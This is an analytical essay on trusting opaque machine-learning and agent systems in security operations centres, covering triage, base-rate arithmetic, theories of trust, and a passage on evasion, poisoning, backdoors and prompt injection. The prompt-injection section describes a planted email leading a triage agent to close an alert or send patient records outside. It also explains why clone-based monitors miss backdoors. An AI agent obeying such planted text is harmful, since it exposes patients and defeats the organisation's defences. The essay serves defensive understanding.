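# Can opaque machine-learning systems be trusted with high-stakes cyber defence?

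## Which security decisions are given to machine learning, and what makes the systems opaque?

Organisations defend their computer networks largely by monitoring them. Every login, file download and network connection leaves a record, and an intruder's records are mixed in with everyone else's. The team that watches for signs of attack and responds to them is called a security operations centre, or SOC. It has far more records to check than people can read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies whose central logging systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

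Machine learning, in which a program derives its decision rule from examples instead of a programmer's instructions, has therefore taken over some of the reading of security data and, in some places, some of the decisions. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can trace an individual decision to reasons that a person can check. Attackers can also deceive them. Whether an organisation can still justify relying on them depends partly on the alternatives, since human analysts and conventional software also fail.

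Cyber defence uses three kinds of software, the oldest of which applies fixed rules. A person describes bad activity in advance, and the software raises an alert when a record matches the description. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this signature detection and notes that it is weak against attacks nobody has described yet.

A classifier turns an event into a list of numbers (the hour, the size of a transfer, how often this account has used this machine) and combines them into a score using weights set during training. If the score is above some threshold, the system raises an alert. Some classifiers train on labelled examples of attacks and harmless activity. Others, known as anomaly detectors, train on a site's normal activity and flag departures from it.

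The newest type of system is the agent, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal. People set the goal and the permissions, and the agent chooses the steps.

### One login, from detection to response

Suppose that at 02:40 an account belonging to a hospital's maintenance contractor logs in from an address it has never used, and a few minutes later starts a legitimate remote-administration tool on the server that holds patients' scans. The contractor may be fixing something, or somebody may have stolen the password. John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training company, describes the work of every security operations centre (SOC) as collecting data, detecting threats, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats.

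At the detection step, a fixed rule catches the login only if someone has already written one that covers it, such as "alert when a contractor account uses an administration tool at night". An anomaly detector can flag the login without such a rule. The address is new, the hour is odd and the account rarely uses this server, and together these facts push the score over the threshold, though none would alone. Running a language model over billions of raw events would be slow and expensive, so agents are more useful for work that supports detection. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, suggests using AI to review samples of logs for things an adversary could do without triggering an alert, and then to help refine the detection logic.

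The next decision is alert triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. Junior analysts traditionally do this. Fixed rules can close whole categories, such as every alert that the hospital's own vulnerability scanner sets off. Classifiers can learn from analysts' past verdicts. Some classifiers only reorder the queue, but the filters that Ndichu and colleagues describe pass or suppress each alert before any analyst sees it. An agent can look up whether the contractor had a job booked that night, check who owns the address, write a paragraph of reasons and recommend closing the alert. If the SOC has authorised it, the agent closes the alert itself.

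If the alert is not dismissed, someone has to establish what happened and how far it went. A scripted playbook fetches the account's recent history in the same way every time. Trained models link related records, such as this login and a phishing email that reached the contractor two days earlier. An agent also chooses what to look up next based on what it has just found, then drafts a report of the incident. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that investigation has become the most common use of AI in security work, named by 47% of the practitioners surveyed. A year earlier, the most common use was anomaly detection.

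Response means disabling an account, cutting a server off from the network or blocking an address. A playbook can do any of these as soon as a condition is met. If that condition is a classifier's score, the classifier has in effect made the decision. An agent can choose which actions to take and in what order. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep a human approval step for high-impact or state-changing actions, and for destructive or irreversible ones such as rolling back data. Among Bromiley's respondents, 39% report already using automated incident response.

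### Why mistakes here are expensive

A false positive is harmless activity treated as an attack, and a false negative, or miss, is an attack treated as harmless. False positives are much easier to discover. If the SOC escalates the contractor's login and it was innocent, the investigation shows that. But if a filter suppresses the alert and the login was malicious, the alert drops out of the queue and quite possibly nobody looks at it again.

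An attack that is missed at first can still be caught later. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that SOCs discover incidents through alerts on individual machines (86%), reports from users (77%), and analysts who hunt for intruders without an alert to prompt them (63%). But a careful intruder gives users nothing to notice, and analysts have to look in the right place.

At the response step, false positives become dangerous too. Disconnecting the hospital's scan server to stop an intruder also prevents the emergency department from seeing scans, even if the alarm was false. In a factory, the same action could halt a production line or leave operators without readings. Crowley considers breaches of industrial and building systems the most likely to do irreversible harm, yet only 16% of respondents said their SOC covers all such systems at risk, and another 29% said it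 covers some. A response system that acts on this equipment may therefore have very incomplete information about it.

Unlike a model that forecasts electricity demand, a security system faces an opponent who is trying to fool it. An intruder chooses the hour, the tool and the address, and may be able to rehearse against a copy of the same product. Axelsson listed, as a problem of self-learning detectors, that an attacker could train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. He also repeats burglars' advice from a 1948 source to try bypassing an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and so are more likely to ignore one set off by accident. Newer methods include altering a malicious file until a classifier passes it, and planting instructions in text that a language model will read.

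### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity

People can mean different things when they call a security product a black box. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers classification systems including spam filters and card-fraud detection, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

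Vendors usually keep the details of their systems secret. The vendor of the hospital's detection product does not publish its features and weights because competitors would copy them and attackers would study them. The second reason is legitimate, so secrecy is harder to argue against here than in credit scoring, for example. This secrecy affects many SOCs. Crowley found that 38% use vendors' AI tools without customising them, while 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own. Contracts, independent auditors and disclosure to regulators can all reduce this kind of opacity.

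A system can be opaque because the reader lacks expertise. An analyst could have the complete model open on her screen and still not understand it, just as the hospital's board would not understand a long set of firewall rules. Training staff or hiring experts fixes this kind of opacity.

Neither remedy helps when a system is opaque because it is complex. A large classifier may combine thousands of features through millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a reason. The vendor's own engineers can recompute the score for the 02:40 login exactly, but they may not be able to say "it scored high because the address was new and the account never uses this server" and know that this is true of what the model did. An agent can write out its reasons, but it generates that explanation in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led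 to the verdict.

Secrecy and lack of expertise apply just as much to fixed rules. Many antivirus signatures are proprietary and few people can read them, but someone with access and training can open the rule and see why it fired. Machine learning adds complexity, though how much varies, since a decision tree with a dozen branches is about as readable as a rule. In Bromiley's survey, the most common worry about adopting AI, at 40%, was transparency and trust in its decisions. That answer doesn't distinguish vendors who won't explain a decision from vendors who can't, which a buyer would need to know.

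### Why most alarms are false

For most detectors, alarms are nearly always false, because attacks are so rare that even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Opacity matters more as a result, because people have to check the alarms.

Two measures are needed. Recall is the share of real attacks that a system catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. Take a network that produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector with 99% recall that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events (its false-positive rate). Both figures sound excellent. In a day the detector gives:

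- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- precision: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

So an analyst who picks an alarm at random has about one chance in a hundred of looking at an attack. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of events that are malicious), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

When only one event in 100,000 is malicious (*b*), precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate (*f*). Raising recall to 100% leaves precision at about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises it to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in every 100,000 harmless events.

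Axelsson made this argument using the example of a small installation with a few dozen users. He assumed that it would produce a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a more realistic recall of 70%, the share falls to 58% with the same false-positive rate. He doubted that operators would tolerate even that proportion of false alarms. No experiments on intrusion detection existed at the time, but studies of control rooms in power stations and mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

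He said that his inputs were assumptions. A more recent measurement looks worse. Ndichu and colleagues cite data from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. That is a hundred times lower than the 1% in the example, though it comes from a single site and presumably leaves out attacks that nobody discovered.

The formula is the same for any kind of detector. Hand-written rules, or a person able to read a million events a day, would raise the same thousand false alarms if they had the same error rates. Explaining the model's decisions wouldn't change that number, though it might make each false alarm quicker to dismiss.

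A second check does help, because the first stage has raised the share of malicious events from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100 among those that remain. If a second checker, human or machine, recognises 90% of the attacks and wrongly escalates 5% of the harmless events, about 9 real attacks and 50 false alarms go forward, and precision rises to 15%. But overall recall drops from 99% to 89%, so roughly one attack a day is now closed as harmless. These figures also assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. That is optimistic when an intruder has worked to make the login look routine, since what looks routine to the first checker will often look routine to the second.

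The same arithmetic makes accuracy nearly useless as a selling point. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of the events in the example correctly. Precision and recall are the figures to ask for, but many teams don't track them. In Bromiley's survey, 37% of practitioners said they track the precision of their AI tools, and 25% said they track recall. The most commonly tracked measure was time and cost savings, at 45%.

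### How common these systems are in 2026

In Crowley's survey of security staff, 79% said they use AI. In Bromiley's, 78% did, up from 50% in 2025. The World Economic Forum reported in January 2026 that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, most often to detect phishing.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of these is a disinterested count of organisations in general. SANS sells training in the subject, security vendors sponsor its research, and Bromiley works for one such vendor. The 444 respondents to the SANS SOC survey came mainly from cybersecurity, finance, technology and government. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that only 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, as The Brussels Times reported in *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Most small firms have no SOC, so both results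 can be true. Four in five is a plausible figure for organisations with a security team, but probably far too high for the rest.

"Use" is also broad enough to include an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot. In Crowley's survey, 36% had made AI a defined part of the SOC's operations, while 43% were using it outside any defined workflow. The surveys may also undercount use, because a team that buys an endpoint product with a built-in classifier may not think of it as AI. Systems that run with very little oversight remain uncommon. In Bromiley's sample, 7% of AI users described their deployment as fully autonomous, which is about 5% of all respondents.

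## What does it mean to trust a security system, and when is trust warranted?

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done. They define reliance as delegating the task while keeping some control, above all the power to stop it. By these definitions, an organisation that lets an AI system run with full autonomy comes close to trusting it.

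The definition builds on Taddeo's earlier work. In an example from her *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed. Bob trusts her, so he doesn't walk there to check. A hospital trusts its triage agent in this sense if nobody checks the alerts the agent closes. If an analyst rechecks some of them every morning and can switch the agent off, the hospital relies on the agent rather than trusting it.

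### The argument against trust

Taddeo and colleagues conclude that trust in AI for cyber defence is unwarranted. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Trusting a system means delegating a task to it with little or no control over how it does the task.
2. Trust is warranted only if someone can assess how likely the system is to behave as expected, and only if that likelihood is high enough for what is at stake.
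3. Nobody can make this assessment for AI in cyber defence, because the systems are opaque, they learn, and attacks on them can stay hidden.
4. So trust in these systems is unwarranted.
5. Organisations can still delegate work to them, provided that they keep enough control to limit the risk.

Under the second premise, an unknown likelihood counts the same as a low one. Taddeo and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a prediction from past behaviour combined with a measure of what the trusting party stands to lose. Without the prediction, nobody can say how big the risk is.

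The third premise rests on several facts about the systems. One is that they are opaque, so if the hospital's classifier wrongly passes the contractor's 02:40 login, engineers may be unable to tell whether the cause was an ordinary error or tampering. Another is that they learn, and a system that keeps updating itself is no longer quite the system that was tested. This second concern is weaker for a classifier that the vendor freezes between releases.

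Hidden attacks are the strongest support for the premise. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Someone with access to the training data might have taught the classifier to pass any login from a machine whose name contains a certain string. The classifier would handle everything else correctly, so a year of good results would look the same with or without the backdoor. Testing doesn't settle the matter either, as Taddeo and colleagues point out, because an input can be altered in far too many ways to test them all.

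### Three requirements for reliance

To make reliance safe enough, they propose in-house development, adversarial training and constant monitoring. They want all three to be required for systems that protect critical national infrastructure, but accept that, because of the cost, smaller firms may adopt them only partially.

In-house development means that the supplier designs and trains its own models, and collects, checks and stores the data itself. A breach at a cloud provider could otherwise give an attacker both the model and the training data. In-house development prevents many attacks but not all, because attackers make the malicious software that a supplier collects as training data. The requirement is also hard to apply to agents, because most run on general language models that a small number of companies train on enormous amounts of text, and few security suppliers could build such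 a model themselves.

In adversarial training, the supplier attacks its own model, retrains it on the inputs that fooled it, and repeats. How well this works depends on how sophisticated the simulated attacker is. Adversarial training is also unlikely to remove a backdoor, because the simulated attacker would have to find the trigger by chance.

For monitoring, the supplier keeps a clone of the system in a controlled environment and regularly runs simulated attacks on it to establish how the system should behave. The monitoring raises an alert if the deployed system departs from the clone by more than a set threshold. Taddeo and colleagues think the threshold could be zero for systems that meet the other two requirements.

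The trouble is that a clone copies the backdoor too. Write *f* for the deployed system and *g* for the clone, and suppose that both receive the same input *x*. With a threshold of zero, the monitoring raises an alert whenever

$$f(x) \neq g(x)$$

But if an attacker planted the backdoor during training, *f* and *g* are the same function, so they agree on every input, including the one that contains the trigger. When the intruder logs in, both systems pass the login as harmless.

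Suppose instead that the clone receives only its simulated attacks, not the hospital's live traffic. The two systems then process different inputs, so the supplier can compare only general patterns, such as how often each one flags a certain type of login. Those patterns will differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the threshold can't be zero, and the supplier won't be able to detect one wrongly allowed login among thousands.

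A clone can reveal changes that happen after the supplier makes the copy. If an intruder alters the deployed model, or if the model keeps learning and learns from poisoned data on the hospital's network, its outputs will start to differ from the clone's. For a frozen model, comparing checksums (short codes computed from each file's contents) would take less computation. Agents are harder to monitor this way because language models usually generate text partly at random, so two untouched copies can classify the same alert differently.

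A second system from another supplier, trained on different data, would be a better check for backdoors, since an attacker is unlikely to have planted the same trigger in both. But the two systems would often disagree for ordinary reasons, and someone would have to investigate. Anne Bailey, an industry analyst writing in Computer Weekly's *Security Think Tank*, recommends using AI without trusting it and mentions clone monitoring as one option. She accepts that monitoring will have gaps of its own, and argues that its cost should be counted as part of the cost of using AI.

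The three requirements therefore help least with the problem on which the argument mainly relied. People can still stop the system, but that helps only in some cases. Let *p* be the chance that the system misbehaves and *L* the greatest loss it can cause when it does. The expected loss is at most *pL*, which can't exceed *L* because *p* can't exceed 1. So relying on the system can be reasonable where control keeps *L* small, even if nobody can estimate *p*. A system that can only disconnect one office laptop for ten minutes has a small *L*. An agent that closes alerts may have a very large *L*, even if the hospital can switch it off in a second, because the hospital won't know to do so if nobody notices that the agent has missed an attack.

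### Does the argument prove too much?

Nobody can fully assess human loyalty either. A hospital can check a security analyst's references and watch her work for five years, but if a criminal group is paying her to ignore one particular login, her record will look as good as anyone else's until that login occurs. This is roughly the same as the backdoor problem.

Exhaustive testing is also impossible for conventional software. A program with 70 independent yes-or-no branches has 2<sup>70</sup> paths through it, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 37 million years. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) cites the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that people can trust software's results even though nobody could test every path through it within a human timescale.

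The argument therefore depends on what "assess" means. If it means ruling out hidden failures, the argument counts against trusting anyone or anything. If it means making a reasonable estimate, machine learning might sometimes pass, and Taddeo and colleagues would have to show that such estimates are worse for machine learning than for analysts or ordinary software.

There are some reasons to think opaque models are harder to trust than employees or ordinary code. Employers know a fair amount about what tempts and frightens people, and the threat of prosecution deters many employees. Engineers can read ordinary code they suspect, but no one can reliably find a planted trigger by reading millions of weights. A criminal group that bribes an analyst gets into one hospital, whereas a backdoor in a popular product could let the group into every organisation that bought it. These are all differences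 of degree, though, and their size is an empirical question.

Taddeo and colleagues could also accept the wider conclusion. Organisations already limit what they leave to any one person, for example by requiring two people to approve a large payment or by logging what system administrators do. The argument would then be a good case against giving anyone or anything unchecked power over a hospital's network, but it wouldn't establish that a classifier deserves less trust than an analyst.

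### Is the definition too strict?

If organisations check everyone to some extent, they may never trust anyone in the strict sense. The claim that they shouldn't trust AI would then be true but not very informative.

The boundary between trust and reliance is also unclear. A SOC might have a filter that closes 100,000 alerts a day, of which analysts recheck 100. This is reliance, because the SOC can switch the filter off at any time. Yet 99.9% of the closed alerts get no second look, which is very close to trust. A manager supervising a person can usually both control how a task is done and stop it, but when software makes thousands of decisions an hour, a SOC can have the power to stop it without controlling how it does the task. More checking would move the SOC further from trust, but it would also use up the time the filter was meant to save.

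An earlier paper by Taddeo avoids the sharp boundary. *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) is about trust between software agents, and measures it by how little effort the trusting agent spends on doing the task or supervising it. If *x* is the share of its resources that it spends, the level of trust is

$$y = (1 - 2x)^3$$

An agent that spends none of its resources has a trust level of 1. The level falls to about 0.5 when the agent spends 10% of its resources, zero at 50%, and −1, or complete distrust, at 100%. The exact curve is a modelling choice, and Taddeo allows other odd powers in place of the cube. On any such scale, an organisation can trust a system more or less, and can ask how much trust the evidence supports.

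The strict definition is still useful. Taddeo and colleagues were responding to plans for standards and certificates, including the EU's Cybersecurity Act and a US executive order on AI, that aimed to make people trust AI systems. A hospital that buys a certified product and then stops checking it trusts it in the strict sense, and Taddeo and colleagues are right to warn against that. Their warning also applies to the few fully autonomous deployments in Bromiley's survey, if nobody reviews what those systems do.

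### Other accounts of trust

Some philosophers think it is a confusion to trust a machine, however well it performs. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, holds that to trust someone is to depend on their good will towards you. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. Baier also observes that people can rely on something they no longer trust. Customers may have to keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, perhaps counting on the new security guards to deter the poisoner.

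Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this kind of account to AI. He distinguishes a rational account, on which trust is just a prediction about performance, from accounts that require the trusted party to act from good will or a sense of obligation. AI can satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him but don't trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* draws the same conclusion about AI in medicine.

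Ryan's practical concern is that calling the system itself trustworthy may let its makers and users escape blame for what it does. This is a fair point about security products, since a vendor that knowingly ships a flawed classifier has betrayed the hospital using it, while the classifier has only failed. But a SOC manager who accepts this still has to decide whether the classifier may close alerts, and its lack of good will doesn't help her. *Keep Trusting* suggests treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a shared core, which seems sensible as long as nobody uses trust in AI to excuse a vendor.

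Psychologists who study automation ask whether people trust it to the right degree. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, but people can trust too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

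Calibration also accounts for the harm of too little trust, which the 2019 argument largely leaves out. A SOC that ignores a good detector will miss attacks it could have caught. Lee and See also ask whether trust is specific, meaning that it attaches to particular functions rather than to the product as a whole. An analyst might have good reason to trust a classifier on mass-produced phishing emails but doubt it on stolen passwords. Taddeo likewise treats trustworthiness as specific to a kind of task.

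But calibrating trust requires people to know what the automation can do. An intruder searches for cases where a SOC trusts its classifier more than it should, so a level of trust that suited last month's attacks may be too high for this month's. Lee and See are right that trust should match the automation's capabilities, but it is hard to know whether a SOC's trust does.

The most direct challenge to the 2019 argument comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations. They accept that most scientific computing is opaque, because nobody can get access to all of its steps and check them. They compare the situation with mathematics, where nobody can examine every whole number one by one, but general methods of proof still justify claims about all of them. For simulations, they think that evidence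 of reliability can come from these sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program computes correctly and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether results hold up when assumptions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the knowledge of experts

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the view to machine learning, as *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) had already done for medicine. Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough to make a system reliable, because developers can manufacture it by choosing their data and settings carefully. He also looks at how experts built and tested the system and whether it fits sound scientific practice. For example, he says reliabilism would count one neural network as unreliable even though it sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about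 95% accuracy.

If reliabilism is right, opacity alone isn't enough to show that trust is unwarranted, because people can have good evidence that a system works without being able to follow its reasoning. Whether explanations are worth having for other reasons is a separate dispute. This weakens the third premise of the 2019 argument, but it doesn't answer the point about hidden attacks, because a system's past success is evidence of how it performs under past conditions, and attackers have some control over the conditions it will face next.

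Reliabilism also needs a stricter test for cyber defence. Durán defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time. Even a detector that never raises an alarm would meet that standard, because most activity is not an attack. A security operations centre needs evidence of how the detector performs on attacks, including attacks by people who know how it works.

### Warranted compared with what?

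In Taddeo's 2010 model, an agent calculates the minimum standard for trusting another from the risks and advantages of doing the job itself. The same comparison makes sense for a SOC deciding whether to trust a system with the hospital's alerts, although the SOC's alternative may be to leave the alerts unhandled.

Suppose the hospital gets 2,000 alerts a day and its analysts read 400, chosen by a simple severity rule. The hospital buys an opaque classifier and has it pick 50 of the other 1,600 for the analysts to read as well. If the classifier has a backdoor, the analysts might waste the time they spend on those 50 alerts, and the intruder's alert might stay unread, as it would have without the classifier. The hospital therefore needs very little evidence about the classifier to justify using it this way.

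Now suppose the hospital lets the same classifier close any of the 2,000 alerts before an analyst sees them. The intruder's alert may have been one of the 400 that a person would have read, so a backdoor can leave the hospital worse off than without the classifier. Letting the classifier close alerts might still be a good decision if tired analysts would have dismissed more attacks than it does. To find out, the hospital needs to measure the error rates of both on similar alerts.

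The comparison changes again if the classifier can disconnect the server that holds patients' scans. At 02:40, the alternative might be to phone an engineer who needs 40 minutes to get to a computer. That delay may do little harm if the intruder is still looking around, but a great deal if the intruder has started encrypting files. If the alarm is false, waiting does almost no harm, while disconnecting the server leaves the emergency department without its scans.

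## What are the known vulnerabilities, and why do they persist?

Attackers can make a machine-learning security system fail in four well-known ways: evasion, poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection. The system can also fail through drift, which doesn't require an attacker.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, such as the classifiers that score logins and files, from generative ones, such as agents. An attack on integrity makes the system give the answer the attacker wants, such as accepting a stolen login. An attack on availability makes the system useless, perhaps by causing so many false alarms that the SOC switches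 it off. An attack on privacy extracts information, possibly enough to build an imitation of the model and practise on it. For generative systems the report adds misuse, where someone gets round the restrictions on what a model will produce, but this matters less to a SOC because its own staff are the users.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input, such as a file or a login | After deployment | The model passes an attack or flags something harmless |
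| Poisoning | Some of the training data | Training or retraining | The model gets worse, either in general or on chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Training data or the model itself, and later an input | Training, then deployment | The model misjudges any input that contains the trigger |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model will read | After deployment | The agent follows the attacker's instructions |

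### Evasion

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The attacker only needs to control something the model will examine, and doesn't need access to the model or its training data. Intruders always have some control, because they write the malicious file or choose how to log in.

Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a login 3 points for a new address, 2 for an odd hour and 2 for a server the account rarely uses, and raises an alert above 6. The 02:40 login scores 7. If the intruder waits until 14:00, a login with the same stolen password scores 5 and raises no alert. The classifier calculates the score correctly, but it measures things that usually accompany a theft, and the intruder can change one of them and still get in.

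Real models have far more features, so the attacker has more to adjust. If *s* is the score, *t* the threshold and *x* the original input, the attacker needs a change *δ* such that

$$s(x) > t \quad \text{but} \quad s(x+\delta) \le t$$

and the changed input must still do its job. An attacker who has the whole model (a white-box attack) can calculate which features affect the score most. One who knows nothing about its internals (a black-box attack) can submit variants and watch the verdicts. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker who can't submit anything can train a substitute model, fool that, and try the same input on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries. Keeping the hospital's model secret therefore slows evasion down but doesn't prevent it.

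Many attackers use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, with techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

Attackers can also alter harmless programs so that a classifier flags them as malware. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, did this by reversing tools that alter Windows malware until a classifier passes it. The reversed tools were about as successful as the originals. If a SOC has authorised its software to isolate machines automatically, an attacker might use this method to get a healthy server disconnected.

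### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model learns something false. To do this, an attacker has to get examples into the data, and security suppliers can hardly avoid collecting examples that attackers made. Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails so that later malicious ones would get through. In another case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, so that systems would misclassify that family.

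An attacker can corrupt a model's training data without controlling the labels. If a supplier takes files from a sharing service and labels them using antivirus signatures, the attacker can submit files whose labels are correct but whose other features mislead the model. In an early demonstration, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate messages.

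Poisoning that damages a whole model can be detected by tracking its precision and recall. Targeted poisoning is much harder to detect. Suppose a supplier tests its classifier on 10,000 attacks, five of which use methods like those of the group that poisoned the data. If the classifier used to catch all five and now misses them, its recall falls by only 0.05 percentage points, say from 99% to 98.95%. The supplier would probably attribute that to chance.

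### Backdoors

NIST's taxonomy treats most backdoors as a kind of poisoning. The attacker usually has to put examples with a trigger into the training data and later put the same trigger into a real input. An attacker who supplies the model or the training code can build the backdoor in directly.

Backdoors exploit the normal way models learn. If every training example from a machine with a certain string in its name is labelled "harmless", the string is an excellent predictor of harmlessness, so training gives it a lot of weight. The same would happen with a genuine pattern, such as logins from the radiology department's workstations. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Someone would have to know why the string predicts harmlessness, and they can't learn that by inspecting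 an opaque model.

Defenders can look for backdoors by checking the training data for unusual clusters, or by searching for a single small change that flips the model's verdict on many inputs. But researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some of them failed on malware classifiers whose poisoned examples had correct labels. Retraining a purchased model on the hospital's own data isn't dependable either, because some backdoors survive it.

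### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in the data a language model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attack is direct if the model's user writes the text, and indirect if the text comes from a third party who controls a source the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Security operations centres (SOCs) are especially exposed to indirect attacks because their AI agents have to read material that intruders have produced. For example, an outsider can choose many of the usernames, file names and email subjects that end up in logs.

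When the hospital's agent investigates the 02:40 login, it may open the phishing email that the contractor received two days earlier. If the email contains what looks like a note from the IT department confirming the maintenance work, the agent may close the alert. Other text in the email might stop it from using one of its tools, or get it to send patient records to an outside address.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces prompt injection to how language models work. A model receives the operator's instructions and the email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions and can mark the email as data, but nothing inside the model enforces the distinction.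 In his view, the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

### Why retraining isn't like patching

When developers find a bug in ordinary software, they can usually locate the faulty code, fix it and test the fix. David C gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database never treats that input as a command.

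A classifier that accepts a stolen login as legitimate has no equivalent faulty line of code. Nobody has a complete written specification of a malicious login. If the hospital had one, it could use that as a rule and wouldn't need a classifier. The supplier can see that the verdict was wrong, but without a specification to check the weights against, it can't tell which of them are wrong.

The supplier has samples instead of a specification. Training finds a boundary that separates most of the known attacks from most of the harmless activity, but many boundaries would do this about equally well while giving different results for inputs unlike any of the samples. Collecting more samples can't resolve all of these differences, because even 100 yes-or-no features have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and a billion samples would cover less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> of them. Testers can't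 try every path through an ordinary program either, but its programmers wrote each branch for a reason and can use those reasons to work out how the program will handle untested inputs. They can't do this with a classifier because its weights don't come with reasons.

Retraining can correct known mistakes but also introduce new ones. Suppose the hospital's supplier learns about the afternoon login and lowers the alert threshold from 6 to 4. The login, which scores 5, now raises an alert, but so does any radiologist's connection to an unfamiliar server from a conference hotel, which also scores 5. The two cases are identical in everything the classifier measures, so no choice of weights or threshold can separate them. The supplier could add another feature, such as whether the contractor has a job booked, but the intruder could then wait for a day with a booking.

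Adversarial training is also a form of retraining and has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Vassilev and colleagues consider it one of the most promising defences against evasion, but report that it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary data, which in a SOC can mean many more false alarms. The supplier also cannot simply add a second model to recognise manipulated inputs, because detecting them is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

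The outlook is worse for language models. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Blocking known phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly. He recommends limiting what the system can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

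This is a judgement about current language models, and a future design might separate data from instructions. Even when a proper fix exists, people may not apply it. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010. Still, a hospital that found a SQL injection flaw in its booking system could remove it.

### Certified robustness

Although nobody can write a full specification for a classifier, a developer can state one narrow property and try to prove it. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a set distance *r* of an input will change the decision. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*,

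$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r$$

where the double bars measure the distance between the two inputs. No attacker can get round this with a cleverer search, however much they know about the model, as long as they stay within the distance.

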